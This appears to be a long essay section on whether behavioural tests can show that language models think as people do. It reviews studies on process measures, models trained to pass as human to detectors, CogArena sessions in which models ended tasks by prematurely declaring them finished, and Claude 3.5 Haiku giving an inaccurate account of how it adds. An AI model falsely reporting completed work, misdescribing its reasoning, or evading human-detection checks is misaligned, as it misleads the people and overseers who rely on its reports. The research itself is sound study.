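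Pylyshyn thought there was no "simple and sovereign" method for finding the basic steps of a mental process. Good evidence can show that an apparently single step consists of smaller ones, but failing to find smaller steps does not show that there are none, because finding them depends largely on the researcher's ingenuity. A null result from a test of how a task is done therefore needs as much care as any other null result.

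### How people search a short list in memory

In 1966 the psychologist Saul Sternberg showed people a list of one to six digits and, about two seconds later, a single digit. They had to say as fast as possible whether that digit had been on the list. Each extra digit in the list added about 38 milliseconds to their response time.

Sternberg inferred that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one at a time and always go through the whole list. If they stopped at a match, they would answer faster when the matching digit came early in the search. Buller reports that the digit's position made no difference to how fast they answered.

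The psychologist James Townsend showed in the 1970s that a parallel search, which makes all the comparisons at once, can produce the same times as the serial, one-by-one search that the straight line on Sternberg's graph looks like direct evidence for. *Cognitive Architectures*, a chapter of the textbook *What Is Cognitive Psychology?*, uses memory scanning to show that psychologists can infer different processes from the same results.

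Suppose one comparison takes 38 milliseconds when the memory system devotes all its capacity to it. A serial search of n digits then takes 38n milliseconds. A parallel search divides the same capacity among n comparisons, so each runs n times more slowly and all finish after 38n milliseconds. The parallel search also explains why a digit's position makes no difference, because no comparison finishes before the others. Buller's inference from Sternberg's results that the brain searches inefficiently therefore depends on the search being serial.

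Measuring the times more precisely would not help, because both kinds of search would produce the same line. Townsend and others developed factorial designs, which vary the difficulty of two comparisons separately. For example, a comparison might take 40 milliseconds if the digit is easy to read and 60 if it is blurred. The table shows how long each kind of search would then take with two digits, ignoring random variation and assuming that parallel comparisons don't slow each other down.

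| Kind of search | Both easy | One hard | Both hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial, makes both comparisons | 80 ms | 100 ms | 120 ms |
| Parallel, waits for both | 40 ms | 60 ms | 60 ms |
| Parallel, stops at the first to finish | 40 ms | 40 ms | 60 ms |

Each hard comparison adds 20 milliseconds to the serial search. In the parallel search that waits for both comparisons, a second hard one adds nothing because it runs at the same time as the first. How the two delays combine is therefore much more important evidence than the total time.

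The design assumes that making one comparison harder does not slow the other. If a parallel search moved capacity from finished comparisons to unfinished ones, its delays could add up as they do in a serial search. Under the design's assumption, *Parallel versus serial processing and individual differences in high-speed search in human memory* (Townsend and Fifić, 2004) found strong evidence of serial search in some people and parallel search in others. The timing of the display also made a difference.

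Buller objects more generally that timing evidence can favour one program over another only if each kind of step in the program corresponds to a particular kind of brain process. Otherwise the same step might take 10 milliseconds on one occasion and 50 on another, and the number of steps could not be inferred from the total time.

This objection matters even more when researchers compare people with machines, because there is no reason to expect a step on a computer chip to take as long as a step in a brain. Researchers can still compare patterns, such as whether both systems slow down on the same problems, but these can mislead too. A typical language model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each word piece it writes, however hard the question is, so a hard question may take it no longer than an easy one unless it writes out more working.

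### Getting the same things wrong

Researchers can also learn how each system does a task by checking which items it gets wrong. Two people might each mistake a dog for a bear in 10 out of 100 photographs. Their scores and their type of mistake would match. But if dark fur misleads one and an unusual camera angle misleads the other, they will get different photographs wrong.

Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues (2018) made this comparison in *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior of Humans, Monkeys, and State-of-the-Art Deep Artificial Neural Networks*. In the study, 1,472 people and five macaques gave over a million responses to 2,400 images. After seeing an image briefly, the viewer chose which of two objects it showed. The researchers also tested the leading artificial vision networks of the time on the same images.

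The networks predicted well which objects people and monkeys would confuse with each other, but failed to predict which individual images of those objects would be hard to recognise. Rajalingham and colleagues could not explain this failure by simple properties of the images or remove it with simple changes to the networks. Averaging over the images of each object would have shown a close match. These results apply to networks from 2018 and earlier, so they are not evidence about current ones.

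Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *COGGYM*, compared 50 recent models with people in 258 experiments on everyday reasoning, such as deciding who is to blame for an accident. For each experiment they calculated R², the share of the variation in people's average answers that a model's answers account for. The best model averaged 0.59 on experiments presented as text. When the researchers split the participants into two halves, one half's average answers predicted the other's with an R² of 0.93.

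Newer and larger models fitted better, though they improved much more slowly than they did in mathematics and programming. Ying and colleagues compared only answers, not response times. A poor fit is evidence that a model and people differ somewhere in how they reach their judgments, but it does not show where. Even a perfect fit would not establish a shared method, because Flanagan's two programs can agree on every number while using different methods.

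### Matching scores on thirty tasks

Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far, reported in *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*. They assembled 30 short tasks, most of them classic psychology experiments. Each task had at most ten trials and took under a minute. They kept data from 97 people recruited online and ran each of three models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, through all the tasks 50 times. At each step, the model received a screenshot and returned an action, which software carried out as a click or a key press.

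Each task had one output measure, such as accuracy or points earned, and several process measures. In the Iowa Gambling Task, for example, players choose repeatedly from four decks of cards with different risks and rewards. The output measure is how well they do, and the process measures include how much they explore at the start, how often they stay with a deck after a win and how often they leave one after a loss.

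On 13 of the 30 tasks, the people's and models' scores did not differ significantly. Rmus and colleagues call this parity, although a non-significant result does not establish equivalence. Here it is fairly good evidence that the scores were close, because comparing 97 people with 150 model runs would detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations about 85 per cent of the time. The typical difference on these tasks was only 0.08 standard deviations.

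The researchers then trained a program to tell people from models on each task, first with the output measure and then with the process measures. They report its success as an AUC, which is the chance that the program rates a randomly chosen person as more human than a randomly chosen model run. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Measures given to the program | Average AUC on the 13 matched tasks | Average AUC on the other 17 tasks |
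|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Process | 0.88 | 0.87 |

An AUC is the same as the proportion correct in a two-choice game, so it converts directly to d′. On the matched tasks, the output measure gives a d′ of about 0.18, which is the edge of the margin suggested earlier for the Finnish Turing test. The process measures give a d′ of about 1.66. (The paper also reports an average of 0.77 for the output measure over all 30 tasks, but the two figures in the table imply 0.69.)

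Two of the tests were versions of the CAPTCHA, in which website visitors pick out pictures to show that they are human. People and models did about equally well, but they clicked on the pictures in different orders and moved differently between rows and columns.

This is good evidence that equal scores can hide consistent differences in behaviour, but it is less clear that the differences are in thinking. People moved a hand to each picture, while the models sent instructions to software, and this alone could change the order of the clicks. The models also did worse than people on many tasks with moving images, which Rmus and colleagues attribute to the models seeing only still pictures of the screen.

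The comparison also favoured the process measures, because the program received several of them but only one output measure. Some of the process measures are more detailed scores of the answers, which may explain part of the gain. In the Stroop task, for example, people name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in blue, and two of the process measures are accuracy when the word and ink agree and accuracy when they conflict. Three of the four authors work for a company called Proof of Human, which gives them an interest in showing that machines remain detectable.

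### Training a model to leave human traces

If a process measure can expose a machine, developers can train the machine to match it. Rmus and colleagues tried this with three tasks: the Iowa Gambling Task, a card-sorting task with a changing rule, and a task in which players pay to uncover numbers before choosing between two rows. They trained some models to predict each choice that people made. They trained others with an additional penalty for each process measure:

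penalty = weight × ((model's value − human average) / human standard deviation)²

For instance, a model that repeats its last choice much more often than people do receives a large penalty until it learns to switch more. The researchers also tested Centaur, which others had trained on more than ten million human choices from psychology experiments. The table shows how often a program that judged process measures accepted each kind of model as human, averaged over the model sizes the researchers trained.

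| Model | Measures used in training | Other measures of the same task | A different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on human choices | 42% | 34% | 17% |
| Trained on choices and process measures | 66% | 39% | 20% |

The program accepted 44 per cent of Centaur's runs, 7.6 per cent of GPT-5's, and none of Gemini's or Claude's. It accepted 90.5 per cent of runs by the largest model trained on process measures.

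If a model has been trained to produce humanlike process measures, those measures are therefore weak evidence that it works as humans do. For the card-sorting task, the extra penalty covered only how much the model improved during the task and how much its accuracy fell when the rule changed, and a model can match those two averages in many ways. The low acceptance rates on other tasks suggest that these models had learned particular patterns instead of a general human way of making decisions.

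A measure of human-likeness can also give a high score to behaviour that is nothing like a person's. In *Mini-Psych-Agent*, Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict people's choices in each of 25 tasks, then scored models by the probability the network gave to their actions. One task was the n-back, in which players say whether each item in a series matches the one a certain number of steps earlier, and most items don't.

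Suppose people answer "no match" on three-quarters of the trials, and the network has learned only this. The score is the average logarithm of the probabilities the network assigns to the answers given, so a higher score counts as more human. Someone who always answers "no match" scores ln(0.75), or −0.29. People score −0.56, because they sometimes give the less common answer.

The same thing happened in the actual experiment, where always answering "no match" scored −0.25 and people averaged −0.46. One version of GPT-5.6 Luna, which had no record of earlier items, answered "no match" 96 per cent of the time. It did no better than chance but scored as more human-like than people did. When the researchers gave it a record, its accuracy rose to 78 per cent and its human-likeness score fell. They also used a second measure, which compares the whole spread of a model's choices with people's and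 does not reward repetition in this way.

### Human effects in models

Some researchers look for particular effects that people reliably show. In *CogArena*, Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models ten behavioural experiments to complete in a web browser, as online volunteers do. They ran four inexpensive models ten times on each experiment, for a total of 400 sessions, and tested each session for effects typical of people. Only 167 sessions passed all the checks for completion. In most of the others, the model ended the session by declaring the task finished too early.

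In the completed sessions, the models reproduced 40 per cent of the testable effects. They always preferred to save more lives in moral dilemmas, and they always cooperated with a partner who had just cooperated. In a foraging game, people stay longer at one food source when the next is harder to reach, but the models did not do this in any of the 32 sessions with enough data.

The models did worst on response times. Seven effects concerned relative speed, such as answering faster when a task is easier, and the models showed them in only 30 of 217 cases. On one task they took about twelve times as long as people, mainly because the model had to process a picture of the screen before each response. Fernandez and colleagues therefore compare faster and slower responses within a session, as Sternberg compared short and long lists, and do not treat absolute speed as evidence about how a model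 decides.

These failures are partly null results. An effect counted in full only if it was statistically significant within a single session of 16 to 200 trials. If a typical person's session showed a given effect only half the time, a rate of 40 per cent would not be far below the human rate. Nobody can check this yet, because no people have taken the experiments on the CogArena platform. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, came closer to the human effects than the other four, but it attempted each experiment only once.

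Memory tests show a clearer difference. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models. People could repeat an average of 6.88 digits in order, while every model repeated 20.

The researchers then asked the models to behave like human participants. This made no difference to digit recall in any model. Reminding the models that people have limited memories made only a few of them more humanlike on that task, and on another task the instructions made GPT-5.4 less humanlike. The models imitated people fairly well only when retelling a story. The difference in memory was therefore hard to hide with instructions, although instructions had easily changed the writing style of the models in Jones and Bergen's conversations.

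Restricting the models' memory worked better. Wang and colleagues gave each model four slots for short summaries, a number based on the common estimate that people can hold about four chunks of information in mind. The models had to answer from these summaries alone. Their scores came much closer to people's on the simpler tasks, but the models did not always forget in the same way as people.

A person and a restricted model can get similar scores on a memory test by different methods. If each remembers seven items out of twelve, the person may remember the beginning and end of the list while the model remembers whatever it put in its summaries. To compare their methods, researchers need to know which items each one forgot.

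Other effects appear in models without any such restriction. After studying words such as "bed", "rest" and "tired", people often remember seeing "sleep", which was not on the list. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, found the same kind of false memory in language models. People also usually remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, but the models did not. However, the models took a recognition test, in which this advantage is usually smaller than when people recall the items unaided, so its absence is weaker evidence of a difference than it would be in a recall test.

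A model can also show the same effect as people for a different reason. In a well-known experiment, 83 per cent of radiologists searching a chest scan for small growths failed to report a picture of a gorilla on it. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) gave language models written descriptions of scans that contained both a growth and another dangerous finding. GPT-4o mentioned the other finding in only 8 per cent of cases when asked for a detailed assessment of the growth, but nearly always mentioned it when asked for everything important.

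Shin thinks the causes probably differ, because language models do not have the limited attention that makes people overlook things. The model may have treated the request as a limit on what to report. Finding the same effect in people and a model is a reason to look for a shared cause, but it does not show that there is one.

### Inspecting the machinery

Researchers can often settle such questions better by examining the system's internal workings. The philosopher Raphaël Millière, in *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken*, argues that they should stop pursuing high test scores and start uncovering the mechanisms that produce them. Examining those mechanisms is no longer a behavioural test, since it uses evidence that the system's responses do not contain.

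In 2025 the company Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traces how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku produces some of its answers. The researchers found that the model adds 36 and 59 by two main routes at the same time. One estimates the sum, and the other uses the 6 and the 9 to work out that the last digit is 5. If the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, then 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

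When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, write down 5 and carry the 1. People also give wrong accounts of their own thinking, as Pylyshyn warned. The model was trained on many explanations of how to add, so its description is poor evidence of how it does sums, though it is evidence of what it has learned about explaining them.

Answers alone would not separate the two methods here, and even a wrong answer might not. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, and so would a model whose rough estimate was too low but whose last digit was right. The researchers identified the model's method by observing its internal activity, then checked their account by changing that activity.

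Inspection also has limits. The researchers worked with a simplified substitute for parts of the model, and they report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If they find no second route in another calculation, their tools may have missed it, just as a short behavioural test may miss a difference in answers.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that have almost the same output. Each network takes the position of a point in a picture and returns that point's colour. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the others to draw the same pictures with a standard method.

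Since a picture has a limited number of points, the researchers could compare the networks' outputs at all of them. For this narrow task, they came close to testing full behavioural equivalence, though such a test is impossible for a conversation. The networks were still organised very differently inside. Changing a single connection in an evolved network that drew a skull could open or close the mouth, while similar changes in the trained network tended to distort the picture in ways unrelated to its parts.

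Block's imaginary lookup machine was meant to show that matching behaviour does not guarantee matching organisation. These networks demonstrate this in practice, without an impossibly large table. However, they are very small, and each draws only one picture. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that large models are disorganised in a similar way.

### Which differences in method matter

A machine whose method differs from one person's may still use a method that other people use. Townsend and Fifić found that some people search serially and others in parallel. To add 36 and 59, some people carry the 1, and others add 60 and subtract 1. As with writing style, differences among people could provide a standard for judging how much a model differs from them. If process measures separate frequent card players from other people as easily as they separate a model from people, the model's AUC is much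 weaker evidence that its method isn't human.

Researchers also need to decide how detailed a description of the method should be. If it is too general, Anna and Ben use the same method simply because both are "answering multiplication questions". If it is too detailed, Anna never uses the same method twice, because her nerve cells never behave in exactly the same way. Most people would say that two calculators with different chips use the same method if they run the same program.

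Pylyshyn separated a mental program from the basic operations that carry it out, which he called the functional architecture. To be strongly equivalent, two minds must go through the same steps at the level of those operations, whatever physical parts perform them. To identify the operations, he proposed that they should not change with a person's beliefs and goals. For example, if someone compared two digits differently depending on what they expected to see, the comparison would not be a basic operation, and a full account of the method would have to break it into smaller steps.

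This rule comes from a theory of the mind in which thinking is the step-by-step processing of symbols. It is hard to apply to a language model, which has no obvious list of basic operations and may spread one calculation over thousands of numerical values. Two researchers could agree on every measurement of how Haiku adds and still disagree about whether it uses the same method as a person who estimates the total and then checks the last digit.

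Flanagan thought that either of his two formulas could count as a genuine explanation of the computer, even though only one described the steps it carried out. Buller replied that the formulas make incompatible claims about the states between input and output. Flanagan and Buller both have a point. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants the answers, but an engineer who wants to change the last step needs to know which program is running.

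## Can one always appeal to a better test that does not yet exist?

Suppose a future language model matched people's choices, errors and timing in every experiment anyone had run. A sceptic could still say that a finer experiment would distinguish the model from people, and could say so again if that experiment found no difference. The most serious objection to the argument from better tests is that no experimental result could refute this reply.

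One successful test would prove that some test can separate two systems, but no number of failed tests would prove that none can, because the next one might succeed. If people who disagree about whether such a test exists each demand proof from the other side, both can keep their opinions indefinitely.

Failing to prove that two systems are equivalent is not evidence that they differ, as the example of the two children who used the same method shows. Anyone who predicts that a better test will find a difference needs some other reason to expect one.

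You can move on to another test after a failure without being dogmatic. Suppose you are 80 per cent sure that your keys are in a chest of ten drawers, and each drawer is equally likely, so each has an 8 per cent chance. You open five and find nothing. The chance that the keys are in the chest has fallen to 67 per cent, but the chance that they are in the sixth drawer has risen to 13 per cent. You can reasonably be more hopeful about the next drawer than you were about the first, as long as you become less sure that the keys are in the chest.

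A sceptic who lists ten tests in advance should become less confident that the two minds differ each time a test detects no difference. But if the sceptic can add another test whenever one detects nothing, the results never force that confidence down.

### The charge of perpetual scepticism

In a February 2026 *Nature* comment, Chen and colleagues criticise hypotheses that are revised after each success, "always predicting failure just beyond current achievements", as "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism".

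Chen and colleagues argue by inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence if it were true. They think no single test is decisive but that evidence accumulates, and they sort it into three tiers. As Johnson explains in the University of California's account of the article, the lowest tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They think the best language models have reached the first two tiers, and they don't require the third because few people reach it.

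They conclude that current models have general intelligence if individual people do, and they say an intelligent system need not copy how human thinking is organised. One of the four, the linguist Leon Bergen (not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests with Jones), told Johnson that models "learned about the world through processes unlike human learning".

Other writers also separate general ability from similarity to humans. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) predicts that machines will combine superhuman ability in some areas with mistakes that few people would make. *Turing cycles* (2026) describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so a machine may have it in one sense but not another.

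The charge of perpetual scepticism therefore applies to people who keep changing their reasons for denying that models are intelligent. Someone can accept everything in the article and still doubt that a model thinks as people do.

### Who is moving the line?

Some critics reply that the enthusiasts have changed the standard. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make this case in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, which expands on their short response in *Nature*. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) originally meant flexible, reliable competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones. They trace this standard to a 2007 definition of intelligence, so on their account sceptics who ask for reliability today are repeating an old demand.

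In a comment at Daily Nous, the philosopher Daniel Story points out a shift within the article. Chen and colleagues start from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can, but call it an anthropocentric bias when critics mention tasks that involve a body.

Money may also depend on where the line for AGI is. In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an expert panel would verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* asks how the panel would decide. Unless its members agree on a criterion beforehand, the losing side will be able to accuse them of moving the line.

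Quattrociocchi and colleagues name checkable differences. In one experiment, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources, and their final ratings often agreed. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgment, while the models tended to give confident ratings. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that similar behaviour alone provides "no insight" into whether the underlying processes support good judgment. This goes too far, because the experiment found the difference by looking at behaviour beyond the final ratings. They also say that models lack lasting goals and struggle with long chains of reasoning. Newer models could prove them wrong, so they are not protecting their view from every possible result.

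### Knowing how a machine works

In *AI and the human mind*, another reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that a person and a language model are not comparable black boxes. Nobody fully understands how the human mind produces behaviour, so we can only explain that behaviour by intelligence. But engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting the next piece of text. Vannacci thinks this principle explains what the models do without any mention of understanding. He would accept evidence of AGI only if a system's known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour.

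How a system came about is relevant evidence, but we can know that a model predicts text without knowing how. Anthropic's researchers knew that Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts text, and they still had to trace its internal activity to find out how it added 36 and 59. One explanation also need not exclude another. For example, a complete account of a calculator's circuits does not show that the calculator isn't adding.

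No computer could meet Vannacci's condition, since everything a program does follows from its mechanism and its inputs. If scientists one day explained the brain just as completely, people wouldn't meet it either. The condition would be more reasonable if "mechanism" meant something narrower, such as repeating common patterns of words. Researchers could then build a program that does only this and look for things that language models can do but the program can't.

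Another complaint is that Chen and colleagues combine a behaviourist definition with an argument from evidence. At Daily Nous, the philosopher Patrick Lin thought their case depended on behaviourism, while Tim Maudlin objected that intelligence is not defined as behaviour and that we can only infer it from behaviour. Combining the two approaches is awkward, as the word "strong" shows. If it means able to lift 100 kilograms, anything that lifts the weight is strong, including a forklift truck. If it means having powerful muscles, the lift is only evidence of strength, and finding a hidden hoist would undermine that evidence.

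Chen and colleagues can answer part of this complaint. Even if intelligence is simply the ability to do a wide range of tasks, nobody can test every task, so testers still have to infer performance on the rest. But this inference also depends on facts about the machine. If its developers trained it on the questions in the test, for instance, its score is weaker evidence of how it will do on others.

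Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, rejects both the definition and the inference. He compares the definition to calling gold a yellow metal, which fails to distinguish it from fool's gold. He also denies that the dispute is about the best explanation of the evidence. He argues that however good stage magicians' illusions become, we know they aren't real magic because we know the kind of methods magicians use. Like Searle, he holds that computers respond only to the form of symbols, so he thinks better performance is just a better simulation.

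The gold example is a good argument against trusting one kind of evidence. But a miner who doubts a nugget can weigh it, since gold is nearly four times as dense as pyrite, and Feser suggests no similar test for intelligence. One reader of his blog asked whether any specific behaviour requires intelligence, so that computers would never show it. Another replied that this missed the point, because no simulation, however good, would amount to thinking.

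If that is Feser's position, he isn't appealing to future tests. He therefore isn't retreating from one failed prediction to the next, but no experiment can support him either. His argument then depends entirely on his premise about computers. We already know that sleight of hand isn't magic, whereas people still disagree about the Chinese room. Nerve cells also respond to electrical and chemical signals rather than to meanings, though Feser probably doesn't think that nerve cells do all our thinking, since his book on human nature is called *Immortal Souls*.

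### Why we trust the inference between people

No test has ever shown that two people have equivalent minds. In 1880 the scientist Francis Galton asked people to picture their breakfast table, and some described vivid images while others reported none. They had presumably talked about breakfast all their lives without noticing the difference. If a null result cannot establish that a person and a machine have equivalent minds, the same is true for two people.

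We ordinarily hold a weaker belief about other people, that their minds are similar to ours in most respects, and we do not base it only on how they behave. People share ancestors, grow up through the same stages and have the same kind of brain, which gives us reason to expect similarities that nobody has tested. A dentist expects an injection to numb a new patient's jaw because it has numbed other people's, and the new patient has nerves of the same kind.

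Chen and colleagues think it unfair that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than models provide. Shared biology also helps to explain why we do this. When we have a short conversation with a stranger, we can interpret it using everything we already know about human beings, but we have no such background for a conversation with a machine.

Maudlin compares this to shopping for fruit. A quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not if many people have been making imitation apples and the shop may sell them. He would more readily accept that an alien made of silicon was intelligent, since it would presumably have evolved somewhat like we did. When another reader asked whether a machine's performance could ever be enough by itself, he said no.

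Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, start from the opposite assumption, that we should credit a coherent, knowledgeable and apparently motivated conversation partner with a mind until we find a special reason not to. They doubt that having skin or a circulatory system matters in principle. But they claim much less than equivalence. They are willing to speak of a model's beliefs and desires but are more cautious about conscious experience, and they note that we credit animals with beliefs without supposing that these work exactly as ours do.

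Even if a machine can have beliefs without a human body, we would still lack shared biology, the usual reason to expect another mind to resemble ours in ways nobody has tested. Evidence about the machine's internal workings could partly replace it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) separates behavioural evidence from evidence about what information a model's internal activity contains and evidence about whether the model uses that information. Researchers can test whether the model uses it by changing that activity, as Anthropic's researchers did with Haiku.

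If such experiments showed that a model stores and loses words by the same steps as people, researchers would have good reason to expect both to forget similar words from an untested list. But this would apply only to memory for words, while shared biology gives us some reason to expect similarity in almost everything.

Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, propose a less detailed comparison. They think requiring a brain and a computer to use the same procedure is too demanding, and suggest looking in both for seven features of problem-solving, including revising failed attempts, coping with uncertainty, and deciding which problems are worth pursuing. They find that current AI systems fall short of this standard because none decides for itself what problem it is solving.

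Their standard has the advantage of applying to both people and machines. But Richardson and colleagues also find the same basic cycle of trial and revision in a swarm of honeybees choosing a nest. Two systems can therefore share much of this process but very little else, so we could not use even a full match to predict how a machine would answer an untried question.

### What an honest appeal requires

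Someone who expects a better test to find a difference can make that claim open to refutation by doing four things in advance:

1. Name the difference and give a reason to expect it.
2. Describe the test that would reveal it, including how people will take the same test.
3. State the largest difference that would be too small to matter.
4. Say which result would make them give up the claim.

The test does not have to be possible yet. In 1970 no scanner could have shown what Owen's team found in 2006, but a doctor could have predicted it and described what a recording should look like. Until the scanner arrived, the doctor would have had to treat patients on the available evidence, without assuming either result.

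People have to take the test too, because a machine's mistake may be one that people also make. Grzankowski and colleagues give the example of asking how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. People readily answer "two", although the story is about Noah, and some early language models did the same. The tester also needs a reason to expect a difference, because some failures reveal little about thinking. For example, models have had trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry" because they read text in word pieces.

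Critics of Centaur, the model trained on millions of human choices, found a test that it could have passed or failed. People need instructions to know what to do in an experiment. If Centaur relied on the instructions in the same way, removing them or making them misleading should have spoiled its predictions. According to Richardson and colleagues, the model often still predicted people's original choices, which suggests that it was not using the meaning of the instructions.

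### An example with word lists

Suppose people and a language model with a restricted memory are given lists of twelve words, and each recalls about seven words per list. Someone claims that the people and the model remember in the same way, and a sceptic expects a better test to show otherwise.

The sceptic names a specific difference, which is that people usually remember words at the beginning and end of a list better than those in the middle. One common explanation is that people have rehearsed the first words more and still have the last ones in mind. The sceptic sees no reason why the model's memory should work like this and expects it to forget words evenly across the list.

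The measure could be an "edge advantage", the share of the first two and last two words recalled minus the share of the eight middle words recalled. If people recall 80 per cent at the ends and 50 per cent in the middle, they average 7.2 words and their edge advantage is 30 percentage points. A model that recalls 60 per cent everywhere also averages 7.2 words, but its edge advantage is zero.

Both sides then agree on a margin. If students and pensioners differ by 10 points on this measure, 10 points is a reasonable choice. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 20 points among people and also among the model's sessions. With the same method as for the Finnish Turing test, adapted to two groups, the number needed in each group is:

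number per group = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² × (20 / 10)² ≈ 69

With 69 people and 69 sessions, the 90 per cent confidence interval extends about 5.6 points on either side of the observed difference. The table shows three possible results, assuming people's edge advantage is 30 points.

| Model's edge advantage | Difference from people, with interval | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 27 points | 3 (−2.6 to 8.6) | The sceptic gives up this difference |
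| 23 points | 7 (1.4 to 12.6) | Undetermined, so they collect more data |
| 12 points | 18 (12.4 to 23.6) | The other side gives up the claim of the same process |

In the second row, an ordinary significance test would detect a difference, but that difference could be smaller than the one between students and pensioners. The researchers should also test a model with unrestricted memory. If it recalls every word, it has no edge advantage, and an experiment that fails to distinguish it from people is not sensitive enough.

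A model could match the edge advantage for another reason, so the sceptic may list a second prediction before the experiment begins. When people count backwards for half a minute before recalling a list, they lose most of the advantage for the last words but keep the advantage for the first. A third prediction could be about falsely remembering a word such as "sleep" after reading a list of related words. According to Grzankowski and colleagues, the leading explanation is that reading the related words automatically activates the missing one in memory. A model that works only from written summaries might make this mistake at a different rate or not at all.

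Textbooks describe all three effects, and a model that recognises the experiment might imitate them. The sceptic can reasonably ask for a new variation, such as a different task during the delay, and for the model to be tested before any humans so that it cannot have learned their results. Both sides would have to agree on this variation before testing begins. If the sceptic asks for it only after the model has passed the original test, the other side can fairly count that result against the sceptic.

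If the model matches people within the margin on every test in the list, the sceptic should concede that the two are equivalent in these aspects of recalling words. The sceptic may still suspect a difference elsewhere, such as in how they understand jokes, but that is a separate claim that needs its own reason and test.
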